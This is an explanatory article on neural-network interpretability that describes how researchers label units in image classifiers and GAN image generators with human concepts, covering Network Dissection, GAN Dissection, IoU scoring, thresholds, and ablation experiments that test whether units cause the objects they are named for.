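# Labelling the Units of Image Generators and Reinforcement-Learning Agents with Human Concepts

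## How units in image classifiers are matched to concepts

Unit labelling is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks. A neural network performs a long series of calculations that training has tuned to some task, but the numbers it computes along the way have no labels. Researchers label a unit, which is one small part of a network, by finding which inputs give it a high value and choosing the word a person would use for what those inputs share, such as "tree", "airplane" or "snow". The work began with image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a category. Researchers later had to adapt the method for networks that produce images and networks that choose actions, because the original procedure relies on features of classifiers that these networks lack.

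### Units, probes and directions

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer consists of small filters. Each filter slides across the picture, or across the previous layer's output, and produces one number at every position. These numbers form a grid called the filter's feature map. Here, a unit is either a filter with its map or, in layers without positions, a neuron with a single value. VGG-16, a 2014 design that comes up repeatedly below, has 13 convolutional layers. The last has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 map.

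A concept is a property that people can name and check, and a concept dictionary is the fixed list of concepts with which researchers compare the units. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the comparison in general form. A unit is a function f that turns an input into a number. A concept is a function c that turns the same input into the probability that the concept is present. To label the unit is to pick, from the dictionary C, the concept most similar to it:

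$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c)$$

Methods differ mainly in what they use for "sim", and all of them estimate it on a finite set of inputs. In the definition, f can be either a single unit or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units (such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another) that researchers treat as one unit. Interest in directions grew because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) summarises, is superposition, in which models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

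One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from many units at once. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes, whose learned weights form a direction. Probing reverses the order of unit labelling, since the researcher starts with a concept and searches for the units that carry it.

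A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate what its direction represents. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes for 148 object concepts on a standard classifier, ResNet50. They then trained a second set using as "positive" examples only pictures that lacked the object but that the ordinary probe had classified as containing it. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second set 74%, where chance is 50%. So a probe for "horse" can do nearly as well with no horses among its examples, presumably by detecting things that often appear with horses, such as fields and fences.

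A sparse autoencoder is a two-part network that researchers train on the activity of one layer to find directions in it without specifying any concepts in advance. The encoder converts that activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given input, and the decoder reconstructs the original activity from the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models such as CLIP, which handle images and text together, individual features found this way represent a single meaning significantly more consistently than the model's own neurons do. The features are unlabelled, so someone still has to match them to concepts.

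### Generators and policy networks

The image generators in the early unit-labelling work were generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014). A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image from the training set or a generated one, and gives the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to make that harder. The generator never receives a real image. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses that it learns only through the discriminator. After training, the generator produces images without the discriminator.

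In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) gives the standard definitions: a policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the value of a state is the total reward expected from there on. Training raises that expected total, so an action that brings no immediate reward can be the right one if it leads to reward later. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy and the value function. The network that computes the policy is called the policy network, and its output is a choice of action.

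### Network Dissection, step by step

Before 2017, researchers labelled a unit by showing people the image patches that gave it the highest values and asking them to write a phrase. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this in *Network Dissection*. In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain that they did so because human inspection does not scale to ever larger networks. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) restated the procedure with somewhat different settings in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Both versions treat each unit as a tool for outlining things in pictures and measure how well it outlines each concept in the dictionary. This requires running the network forward on a set of images, but no training.

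Matching units to concepts requires images in which the concepts are outlined. For the 2017 version, the researchers merged five existing datasets into Broden, in which people had marked most concepts down to the pixel (textures and scenes apply to whole images). Broden has 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes, each of them an English word with at least ten sample images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". In 2020 the researchers replaced the human annotations with those of a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which thing, and the dictionary grew to 1,825 concepts. Most of these are object parts, partly because the researchers also entered the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object class. A segmentation model can label images that no person has outlined, which later made it possible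 to apply the method to image generators.

Next the researchers pass every image through the network and record the unit's feature map, which is much coarser than the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, a 14-by-14 map covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value represents a 16-by-16-pixel patch. The researchers then enlarge the map to the size of the outlines using bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.

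The enlarged map still has continuous values, but an outline requires a yes or no at every pixel. The researchers therefore pool the unit's values over all positions in all images and set a threshold that only the top 1% exceed (the 2017 version kept the top 0.5%). The unit counts as active wherever its value is above the threshold. Because each unit has one threshold for the whole image set, a unit that responds to airplanes may be active across half of one photograph and nowhere in the next hundred.

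Now there are two sets of pixels for each pair of unit u and concept c: the active ones, A, and those that belong to the concept, L. Their overlap divided by their union is the IoU, also known as Jaccard similarity:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{|A_u \cap L_c|}{|A_u \cup L_c|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 300 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both groups. The union is 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 80/320 = 0.25. Of the unit's 100 active pixels, 80 show trees, but the unit misses 220 other tree pixels, which lowers the score. A unit that was active everywhere would miss no tree pixels but would also score badly, because the union would be the whole image. In the real procedure, the researchers add up the overlaps and the unions over all the images before dividing, so images with more tree pixels have more influence on the score.

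Finally, each unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU. Even a unit that matches nothing has a highest-scoring concept, so the researchers also require a minimum score of 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a unit that is active in 1% of places can score at most 0.10 on a concept that covers 10% of all pixels, and it can never reach 0.04 on a concept that covers more than a quarter. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes how many units get a label but hardly changes how the networks rank.

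### Whether single units deserve names

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the same layer do. If they don't, we would learn little about a unit from its label. This was a serious possibility in 2017, because earlier work had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them. The test used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones, and then dissected the mixtures. The rotation destroys no information, and the next layer can undo it exactly, so the network classifies just as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

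So the network's own units match human concepts better than random directions do. The experiment does not show whether other directions would match even better, and probes and sparse autoencoders try to find such directions.

The same researchers asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of phrases that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The 37% was low largely because the dictionary's colours and textures did not cover what units at that depth respond to. Some disagreements were less clear-cut, as when the procedure named a unit "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines".

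### The scene classifier

The best-known results come from the 2020 version and concern a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network, now old, has an accuracy of 53.3% (guessing gives 0.27%). It is a good test case because it was trained without labels for the objects in the pictures. Bau and colleagues found that the 512 units of its last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units match only 28 object classes but slightly more parts, 25. Several units often match the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head".

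Unit 150 is one of the airplane units, although the training data have no label for airplanes. The data do contain airfields, hangars and runways, often without an airplane in view. The unit's IoU with "airplane" is 9.0%, well below the 0.25 in the worked example. The segmentation model may be part of the reason, since it averages an IoU of only 23.4% on object classes. A second, more convincing test used no outlines. The researchers took ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled object photographs, and used only the unit's peak value to separate airliners and warplanes from everything else. A simple threshold gave 85.6% accuracy, with both groups counting equally. This suggests that the unit's value carries a good deal of information about airplanes, though the unit may respond to other things too.

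### Removing units

A match between a unit and a concept is a correlation, so a unit might be active on snow even if the rest of the network doesn't use its output. To test whether the network uses particular units, Bau and colleagues set them to zero (ablation), without retraining the network or changing anything else. They then measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, a two-way test in which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

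Their main example is "ski resort". They first removed each of the 512 units on its own and ranked the units by how much damage this did. They used training images for the ranking and separate images for the results. The four most damaging units to remove were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing units in groups had the following effects.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
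|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing those 20 units leaves the network barely able to recognise a ski resort but hardly affects how well it recognises other scenes. With only those 20 units, the network still recognises ski resorts but almost nothing else. The researchers repeated the experiment for each of the 365 scenes and found that removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

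This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on a few units for each kind of scene, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the ranking didn't use them. The accuracy would have dropped just as far if dissection had named the snow unit "white wall". The labels do make sense for a ski resort, which supports them because they played no part in choosing the units. Units that rank among the top four for many different scenes also tend to have higher IoU scores than units that matter to one scene or none.

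### What the procedure takes for granted

Network Dissection needs an input image to compare the unit with, a ready list of labelled concepts, and a spatial map for every unit. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored methods for labelling classifier units by the correlation between a unit's values and the estimated presence of the concept in its label. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection scored 0.12 and the best method with one-concept labels scored 0.24. Network Dissection probably scored lower because its list lacks the animal species that such a network has to tell apart, and the researchers think it might do better on networks trained on scenes. On a vision transformer, the scores were 0.03 and 0.30. The units tested there have one value per image and no map, so the researchers had to copy that value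 to every position before they could run Network Dissection.

Newer methods for classifiers need neither the fixed list nor the map. In *LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the unit's average value on those pictures determines the label's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another label. For one unit, the best match in the starting list was "pool table", which scored 0.88. By the third round, the method had found "weightlifting", which was not in the list and scored 1.46. The researchers still show the network pictures and record the unit's response.

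A generator has no input image. Its convolutional units do have maps, and a segmentation model can outline the trees in its output, but a unit cannot be detecting anything in that output because it is active before the picture exists. Many agents have no input or output images, no collection of labelled examples and no maps. The policy network of a walking robot, for example, may take in joint angles and give out motor commands, with each unit in between producing a single number. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described concept-based analysis as underused for agents, eight years after Network Dissection. As one starting point, *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) records the activity of a trained agent's units over several episodes, together with the changes in its movement, and looks for units whose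 activity goes with particular movements.

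## What a concept means inside an image generator

In an image generator, researchers look for the concept in the output picture, because the input is just random numbers. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gave the first systematic account of generator units on this basis. In that paper, a "tree unit" is one whose feature map has high values where the output picture shows trees.

The general definition of unit labelling needs only one change. Call the random numbers z and the generator G, so that the picture is G(z). The unit's value f(z) depends on z. So does the concept, but only by way of the picture: to find out whether "tree" is present for a given z, someone has to run the generator to the end and look. The label is then

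$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f,\; c \circ G)$$

where c ∘ G means "generate the picture, then check it for c".

A generator's units are active before the object appears in the image, the reverse of the order in a classifier. In the kitchen generator of the 2020 study, unit 381 is active where lamp shades are about to appear. Bau and colleagues describe it as part of the calculation that produces a lamp shade, rather than as a detector.

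On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write that unit 365 of a church generator "draws trees" and unit 43 "draws domes". A match between a unit's activity and a concept is only a correlation, so that wording needs support from an experiment that switches the unit off. They also explain that the matches matter because units that match trees of many shapes, in many different scenes, are evidence that a generator builds scenes out of objects rather than reproducing pictures memorised in training.

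### What every layer must contain

A generator can be split after any layer. The layers before the split turn the input z into feature maps, r = h(z), and the layers after it turn those maps into the picture, x = f(r). Because the later layers receive no other input, if the picture shows a tree, r must already contain the information needed to produce that tree in that place. Bau and colleagues therefore argue that the question is what form the information about a visible object takes, not whether the layer contains it.

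Classifiers are different in this respect. Their layers can discard information, so a probe that finds trees in a late layer has shown that the information survived that far. In a generator the same result is a foregone conclusion. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the same observation, and for that reason they ask how simple a probe can be and still succeed. (The argument is slightly too strong for StyleGAN, a later family of generators, in which fresh random noise enters at several layers and can still alter details.)

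To say what a useful answer would look like, Bau and colleagues split the layer's values at a set of positions P into two groups:

$$\mathbf{r}_P = (\mathbf{r}_{U,P},\; \mathbf{r}_{\bar{U},P})$$

U is a chosen set of units and Ū is all the other units in the layer. The layer represents a class of object explicitly if the appearance of that object at P depends mainly on U and hardly at all on Ū. For example, a layer with 512 units on an 8-by-8 grid has 512 numbers at each position. Perhaps 20 of them determine whether a tree appears there, and the other 492 could change without adding or removing one. Or the tree may depend on a pattern across all 512, and no small group means much by itself. The layer holds the same information in both cases, but naming units makes sense only in the first.

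The definition is a matter of degree, since "mainly" has no set threshold. It is trivially true if U contains every unit in the layer, so it is informative only when U is small. It also concerns what would happen if the units' values changed. Dissection doesn't test this, because it only compares active regions with tree regions, so the units it finds are only candidates for U.

### Dissecting a generator

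The generators tested were Progressive GANs, which train first on very small pictures and then on larger ones. Each had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, churches or kitchens, without labels for the objects in them. The kitchen generator turns 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers. Its units' maps start at 4 by 4 and get larger in later layers. Layer 4 has 512 units with 8-by-8 maps, layer 5 has 512 units with 16-by-16 maps, and layer 14 has 32 units with 256-by-256 maps. The last layer outputs the red, green and blue values.

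The researchers feed random numbers to the generator and save every unit's feature map. They then run a segmentation model on the finished picture, because a newly generated picture has no hand-drawn outlines of its objects. The 2018 dictionary had 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, plus the halves of each object class. As in Network Dissection, the researchers then enlarge the map, apply a threshold, and compute the IoU between the unit's active region and the concept's region over a sample of pictures (1,000 in 2018). This works because position carries over from layer to layer in a convolutional generator. The top left of an 8-by-8 map feeds mainly into the top left of the picture, and each value in the map corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

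The two versions of the method set the threshold differently, and this affects the scores a great deal. In 2018 each pair of unit u and concept c had its own threshold:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_{t} \; \frac{I(\mathbf{r}_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(\mathbf{r}_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

Here r with the arrow is the enlarged map of unit u, and s_c(x) marks the pixels of the picture that belong to c. The formula compares whether the unit is active at each pixel with whether the concept is present there. I is the mutual information between these two facts, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair. The quotient, called the information quality ratio, is 0 if the two facts are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate set of pictures, since choosing it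 on the pictures used to compute the score would inflate the score.

The 2020 version used the same rule as for the classifier. Each unit had one threshold for all concepts, set so that only the top 1% of the unit's values exceeded it.

This choice can greatly change a unit's score, as an invented example shows. Suppose trees cover 20% of all pixels. At a high threshold, a unit is active on 1% of pixels, all of which show trees. At a lower threshold, it is active on 20% of pixels, three quarters of which show trees. The information quality ratio is 0.03 at the high threshold and 0.25 at the low one, so of these two the 2018 rule selects the low one, giving an IoU of 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. The 2020 rule selects the high one, giving an IoU of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. Because the same unit can get such different scores, scores from the two versions should not be compared.

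The 2018 cut-off was less strict than the 2020 one, although the two look alike. In 2018 a unit counted as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which unit and segmentation agree, exceeded 0.75. In 2020 the IoU had to exceed 0.04. If a unit is active on a random tenth of all pixels and an unrelated concept also covers a tenth, they overlap by chance on 1% of pixels. This gives an IoU of 0.053 and a pixel accuracy of 0.82, enough to pass in 2018. Under the 2020 rule, an unrelated unit would score about 0.01 on the same concept and fail. Because the 2018 cut-off was low, a count of "interpretable units" from that year is less trustworthy than a high individual score.

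*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) still used the tuned threshold. The 2020 rule is better in one respect, because the researchers could apply it to both a classifier and a generator with the same segmentation model.

### What the units match

The best-known match is unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator, which Bau and colleagues labelled "table" with an IoU of 0.34. The tables it matches vary in colour, material, shape, angle and clutter, so the unit is not tied to one pattern of pixels. A "sofa" unit in layer 4 of a living-room generator scored 0.29. Both scores are high for such coarse maps and far above chance.

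But neither unit is the only one that matches its object. In that layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 of the 512 units match sofas, so it is misleading to speak of "the" table unit. The candidates for U in the case of tables are still a small set, about 6% of the layer. The matches alone don't show whether these 31 units do the same job or divide it among them.

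The labels reflect what the training photographs show. Generators trained on kitchens have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. One trained on conference rooms has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

A generator's object units are in its middle layers. This is surprising because a generator is laid out like a classifier in reverse, from a short list of numbers to a full picture. The scene classifier has most of its object units in its last convolutional layer, so one might expect a generator to have them in its first. In the living-room generator, which has 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer match an object, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, the units match materials, edges and colours.

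In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found the same profile in the kitchen generator under the stricter rule. Layer 5 matched the largest number of different objects and parts. They counted 19 units there that match whole objects, 41 that match parts, one that matches a material and six that match colours. But in the last layer of the classifier, whole objects outnumber parts by more than two to one.

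Layer 12 illustrates the argument about information, since it must contain everything needed for the sofa that is about to appear, yet hardly any single unit there corresponds to sofas. By that stage the sofa consists of edges and patches of colour. The lack of matches in the first layer is harder to interpret, because a 4-by-4 map divides the picture into blocks of 64 by 64 pixels. These are too coarse to outline a lamp, so a unit there might influence lamps and still get a poor IoU. Xu and Zheng, who read objects from whole layers instead of single units, also found that the layers richest in recognisable objects are often near the middle, in Progressive GANs and in two generations of StyleGAN. The middle peak is therefore not limited to single units, although coarse early maps would limit their method too.

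Better generators have more matching units. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. The second version also gives the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which raised the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. The third version rescales the values at each position during the calculation, which raised the number of matching units by another 19%. Over a single training run on bedrooms, the number of matching units, the variety of their labels and their average IoU all rose.

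The number of matches could rise for two reasons, and the comparison doesn't separate them. The network may be gradually learning what a bedroom consists of, which is how the researchers read the result. But the segmentation model learned from real photographs, so it should work better on realistic pictures, and it could find more matches even if the units stayed the same.

### Windows without the window unit

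Unit 314 of the kitchen generator is labelled "window". To test how well it matches windows, Bau and colleagues compared its peak value in 800 pictures where windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 where they did not. A threshold on the peak value predicts whether a picture will have a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unit 314 is strongly associated with windows, but the generator often produces large windows while the unit stays below its threshold. In a classifier, this would be an error, because the unit would have failed to detect a window in the photograph. A generator has no existing window to detect, so the window came about in some other way, and the researchers suggest that other units can produce windows too. "Window unit" can therefore mean at most that the unit is one of several contributors, not that windows depend on it.

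If a concept is spread over many units, a weighted combination of them should track it. Xu and Zheng tested this by enlarging every feature map in the generator to full size and stacking them, so that each pixel has several thousand values (5,376 in one bedroom generator). They then trained one set of weights per class:

$$\mathbf{S} = \sum_{i} \mathrm{up}(\mathbf{T}_i \, \mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here x_i stands for the feature maps of layer i, T_i for the weights, and "up" for the enlargement. Each pixel gets the class with the highest total. This is a linear probe applied at every pixel, and the weights for each class form a direction. Labelling a single unit is the special case where all the weight is on that unit.

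They trained the weights on 51,200 generated pictures and tested them on 10,000 others. For a Progressive GAN trained on churches, the average IoU across classes was 51.3%. A more complex, nonlinear reader reached only 53.0%, so a weighted sum could recover most of the same information. For the StyleGAN2 generators, training on just 16 labelled pictures gave 74% to 88% of the score from the full training set, which also suggests that the information has a simple form.

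IoU varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In the church generator, sky scores 91%, building 88% and tree 45%. IoU also depends as much on how a concept appears in the pictures as on the units. In a bedroom generator, bed scores 70% and table only 12%, even with every unit contributing, whereas a single unit in the dining-room generator reaches 34% on tables, most likely because tables are large and central in pictures of dining rooms and small in pictures of bedrooms.

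Xu and Zheng's result weakens the case for treating single units as special, but doesn't refute it. Objects are easy to read from all the units together, though the small sets found by dissection may still be important. A direction that is good for reading trees isn't necessarily the one the generator uses to make them.

### Concepts that are missing from the dictionary or the pictures

Unit 11 in layer 4 of a living-room generator activates on white stripes along the top and bottom of the picture. These are letterbox bars, which the generator presumably learned from photographs that had them. The pattern is obvious to a person, but the segmentation model has no category for it, so the unit gets no confident label. Bau and colleagues expected better segmentation models to reduce such gaps. Later methods write labels in free text, so they don't need a fixed list of categories.

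A concept in the dictionary can also go unmatched because the generator seldom produces it. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation model on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real photographs and compared the area that each class covered. A generator of church images produced too few people, cars and fences. Dissection can hardly find a "person" unit in a generator that leaves people out. This limit applies only to generators, because researchers can always add photographs of people to the images they show a classifier.

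To sum up the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The μ terms are the average pixel counts of all classes in generated (g) and training (t) pictures, and the Σ terms describe how those counts vary together. The distance is zero if the averages and the variation match in both sets. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an earlier kind of GAN), 85.2 for a Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The same segmentation model labels both sets, so mistakes it makes equally often on both tend to cancel out, but mistakes it makes only on generated pictures do not.

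A low count of people could mean that the generator leaves people out or that it makes them so badly that the model counting them fails to recognise them. To check, the researchers took real photographs with people in them and searched for the closest picture to each that the later layers of the generator could produce. Large human figures were missing from these reconstructions, with no smeared or distorted shape in their place. The search could have missed a better reconstruction, but it reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so the generator probably does leave people out.

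### When the segmentation model is wrong

Every label in a dissected generator depends on the segmentation model, which is far from perfect even on real photographs. Its average IoU on them is 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, and lower still for objects. On generated pictures, it can also mark things that are not there. Bau and colleagues found units labelled "sky", "ground" and "building" in a WGAN-GP trained on bedrooms, because its pictures were so distorted that the segmentation model mislabelled them.

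They address this by dropping the units associated with unrealistic pictures. For each unit, they generate 200,000 pictures, keep the 10,000 in which the unit is most active and compare these with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The FID compares the statistics of an image classifier's internal activity on the two sets, and a lower value means the pictures are more similar. Dropping the units with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels from the bedroom generator.

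The FID filter is sensible but crude. The 10,000 pictures that activate a unit most strongly are deliberately unrepresentative, so a unit for something rare but well drawn could also get a bad score. In one layer of 512 units, people picked out 20 with visible flaws in their pictures, and only 10 of these were among the 20 with the worst FID. The right cut-off also varies between sets of pictures. The filter doesn't check labels, so if the segmentation model mislabels a realistic picture, the error remains.

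The problem persists as generators become more realistic, as one test for text-to-image models shows. *GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector trained on photographs, together with a model that matches images to text, to check whether a generated picture matches its prompt. On release, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures, close to the 88% agreement between people. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight generators, using more than 23,000 human judgements. The automatic and human scores were close for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8% and 42.5%), but far apart for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025 (75.4% and 93.1%). *EPIC* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to re-examine pictures that the old test had failed, and found disagreements in every category.

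The bedroom model's distorted pictures led to labels for things that were absent, but the old test now makes the opposite error and rejects good pictures that people accept. Some of those rejections come from the test's rules about position and colour rather than from failures to recognise objects, so the 17.7-point gap would not apply directly to dissection. Still, anyone who dissects a new generator with an old segmentation model should first check that model against people's judgements of the new generator's pictures.

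### Comparing the labels with people's

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against people's for one layer of one generator, the 512-unit layer 4 of a Progressive GAN that generates living rooms. For each unit, five to nine online workers looked at the pictures in which it was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. This produced 3,728 descriptions.

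For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the workers used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Dissection gave a confident label, meaning an IoU above 0.05, to 154 of those 201. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 of the 154, and most of the others were closely related words, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, most workers judged the automatic label accurate for 149 of the 154 units and the human label accurate for all 201.

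When people agree on what a unit's pictures have in common and dissection labels the unit with high confidence, the automatic label is nearly always acceptable. In a similar test on AlexNet, raters accepted only 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, though the two tests selected their units differently. The low cut-off of 0.05 evidently did little harm among these units.

For the five rejected labels, the workers had judged each unit by its 20 strongest pictures, while dissection had counted every active region in 1,000 pictures. One unit highlights mostly sofas in its top pictures, so the workers called it "sofa". Over the larger sample it is active mostly on ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling". Both labels are partly right, but one word can't convey that the unit goes with sofas when its values are highest and with ceilings more often overall.

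People agreed on a word for the remaining 47 of the 201 units, but dissection had no confident label for them, in some cases because the dictionary lacked the concept, as with the letterbox bars. People did not describe the other 311 units in the layer consistently, and the second round did not test any labels dissection gave those units.

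## Whether a labelled unit causes the object it is named for

A generator's unit may match the trees in the generated pictures because it helps to produce them, or because earlier layers drive both it and the other units that do produce them. In the second case, the unit would still get a high IoU and a sensible label, but switching it off would change nothing. To tell the two cases apart, Bau and colleagues changed the values of units partway through the calculation and compared the resulting pictures.

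### Switching units off and on

The later layers of a generator turn the feature maps r into the picture, x = f(r). The researchers choose a set of units U and a set of positions P, and leave every other value in the layer as it was. From the same random numbers they then make two altered pictures:

$$x = f(\mathbf{r}_{U,P},\, \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_a = f(\mathbf{0},\, \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_i = f(\mathbf{k},\, \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U,P}})$$

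Ablation sets the chosen values to zero, which gives x_a. Insertion sets them to k, a list with one fixed value per unit, which gives x_i. For doors, k holds each unit's average value at positions where the picture shows a door, with more weight on positions the door covers more fully.

The average causal effect of the units on a class c is the difference between the two altered pictures:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

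As in dissection, s_c marks the pixels that belong to c. E is the average over random numbers and positions. The difference in pixels can only be small for a rare class, so the researchers divide it by the share of pixels that the class normally covers. If doors normally cover 2% of pixels, but 6% after insertion and 1% after ablation, the normalised effect is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5.

Of that 2.5, insertion contributes (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and ablation contributes (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Ablation can never contribute more than 1, since it can't remove more doors than there are, but insertion can contribute far more when a class is rare. A set of units that did nothing when ablated and raised doors to 7% when inserted would also score 2.5. Units can therefore score highly because they are enough to produce a door, even if doors don't normally depend on them. Separate figures for ablation and insertion are more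 informative, and most of the results below take that form.

### Finding a set of units

Bau and colleagues found that an object usually depends on more than one unit, so they looked for sets of 20. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, far too many to try. The 2018 method instead gives each unit u a weight α_u between 0 and 1, which says how strongly to intervene on it. With a weight of 0.3, ablation lowers the unit's value by 30% and insertion moves it 30% of the way to its value in k:

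$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha) \odot \mathbf{r}_{P},\; \mathbf{r}_{\overline{P}}\big) \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot \mathbf{k} + (1-\alpha) \odot \mathbf{r}_{P},\; \mathbf{r}_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each unit gets its own weight. The search looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalizes the overall size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search would tend to include every unit.

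The weights start in proportion to each unit's IoU with the class, with the best match at 1. The researchers then adjust them by gradient descent. At each step they draw new random numbers and positions, make a small change to the weights calculated to lower the total, and set any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. When the search ends, they keep the 20 units with the highest weights.

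Most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where no door will ever appear, so the search uses only selected positions. Half of them already show a door, and the other half show none but would get one if all 512 units were set to k. For the final measurements, the researchers drop this selection and ablate units over the whole picture, or insert them at positions drawn evenly from all of it.

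In 2020, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the class. This method is worse at finding the most powerful set, but it tests the labels better because the IoU ranking uses only the match between unit and picture. A search for causal effect will find an effective set if one exists, whatever its units respond to. If ablating the 20 units that best match trees removes trees, then the match was a good guide to the units' causal effect.

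### Trees, furniture and doors

Ablating 20 tree units in layer 4 of the church generator cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, the buildings stayed as they were, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. This is good evidence that the 20 units together help to produce trees, but weaker evidence about any one of them, since a few could account for the whole effect. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the other 492 units can produce trees too.

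The 2018 experiments used sets of units that the search had found. In a conference-room generator, ablating the 20 units found for people, curtains or windows removed most of the objects of that class. Tables and chairs got smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object such as a painting replaced the window.

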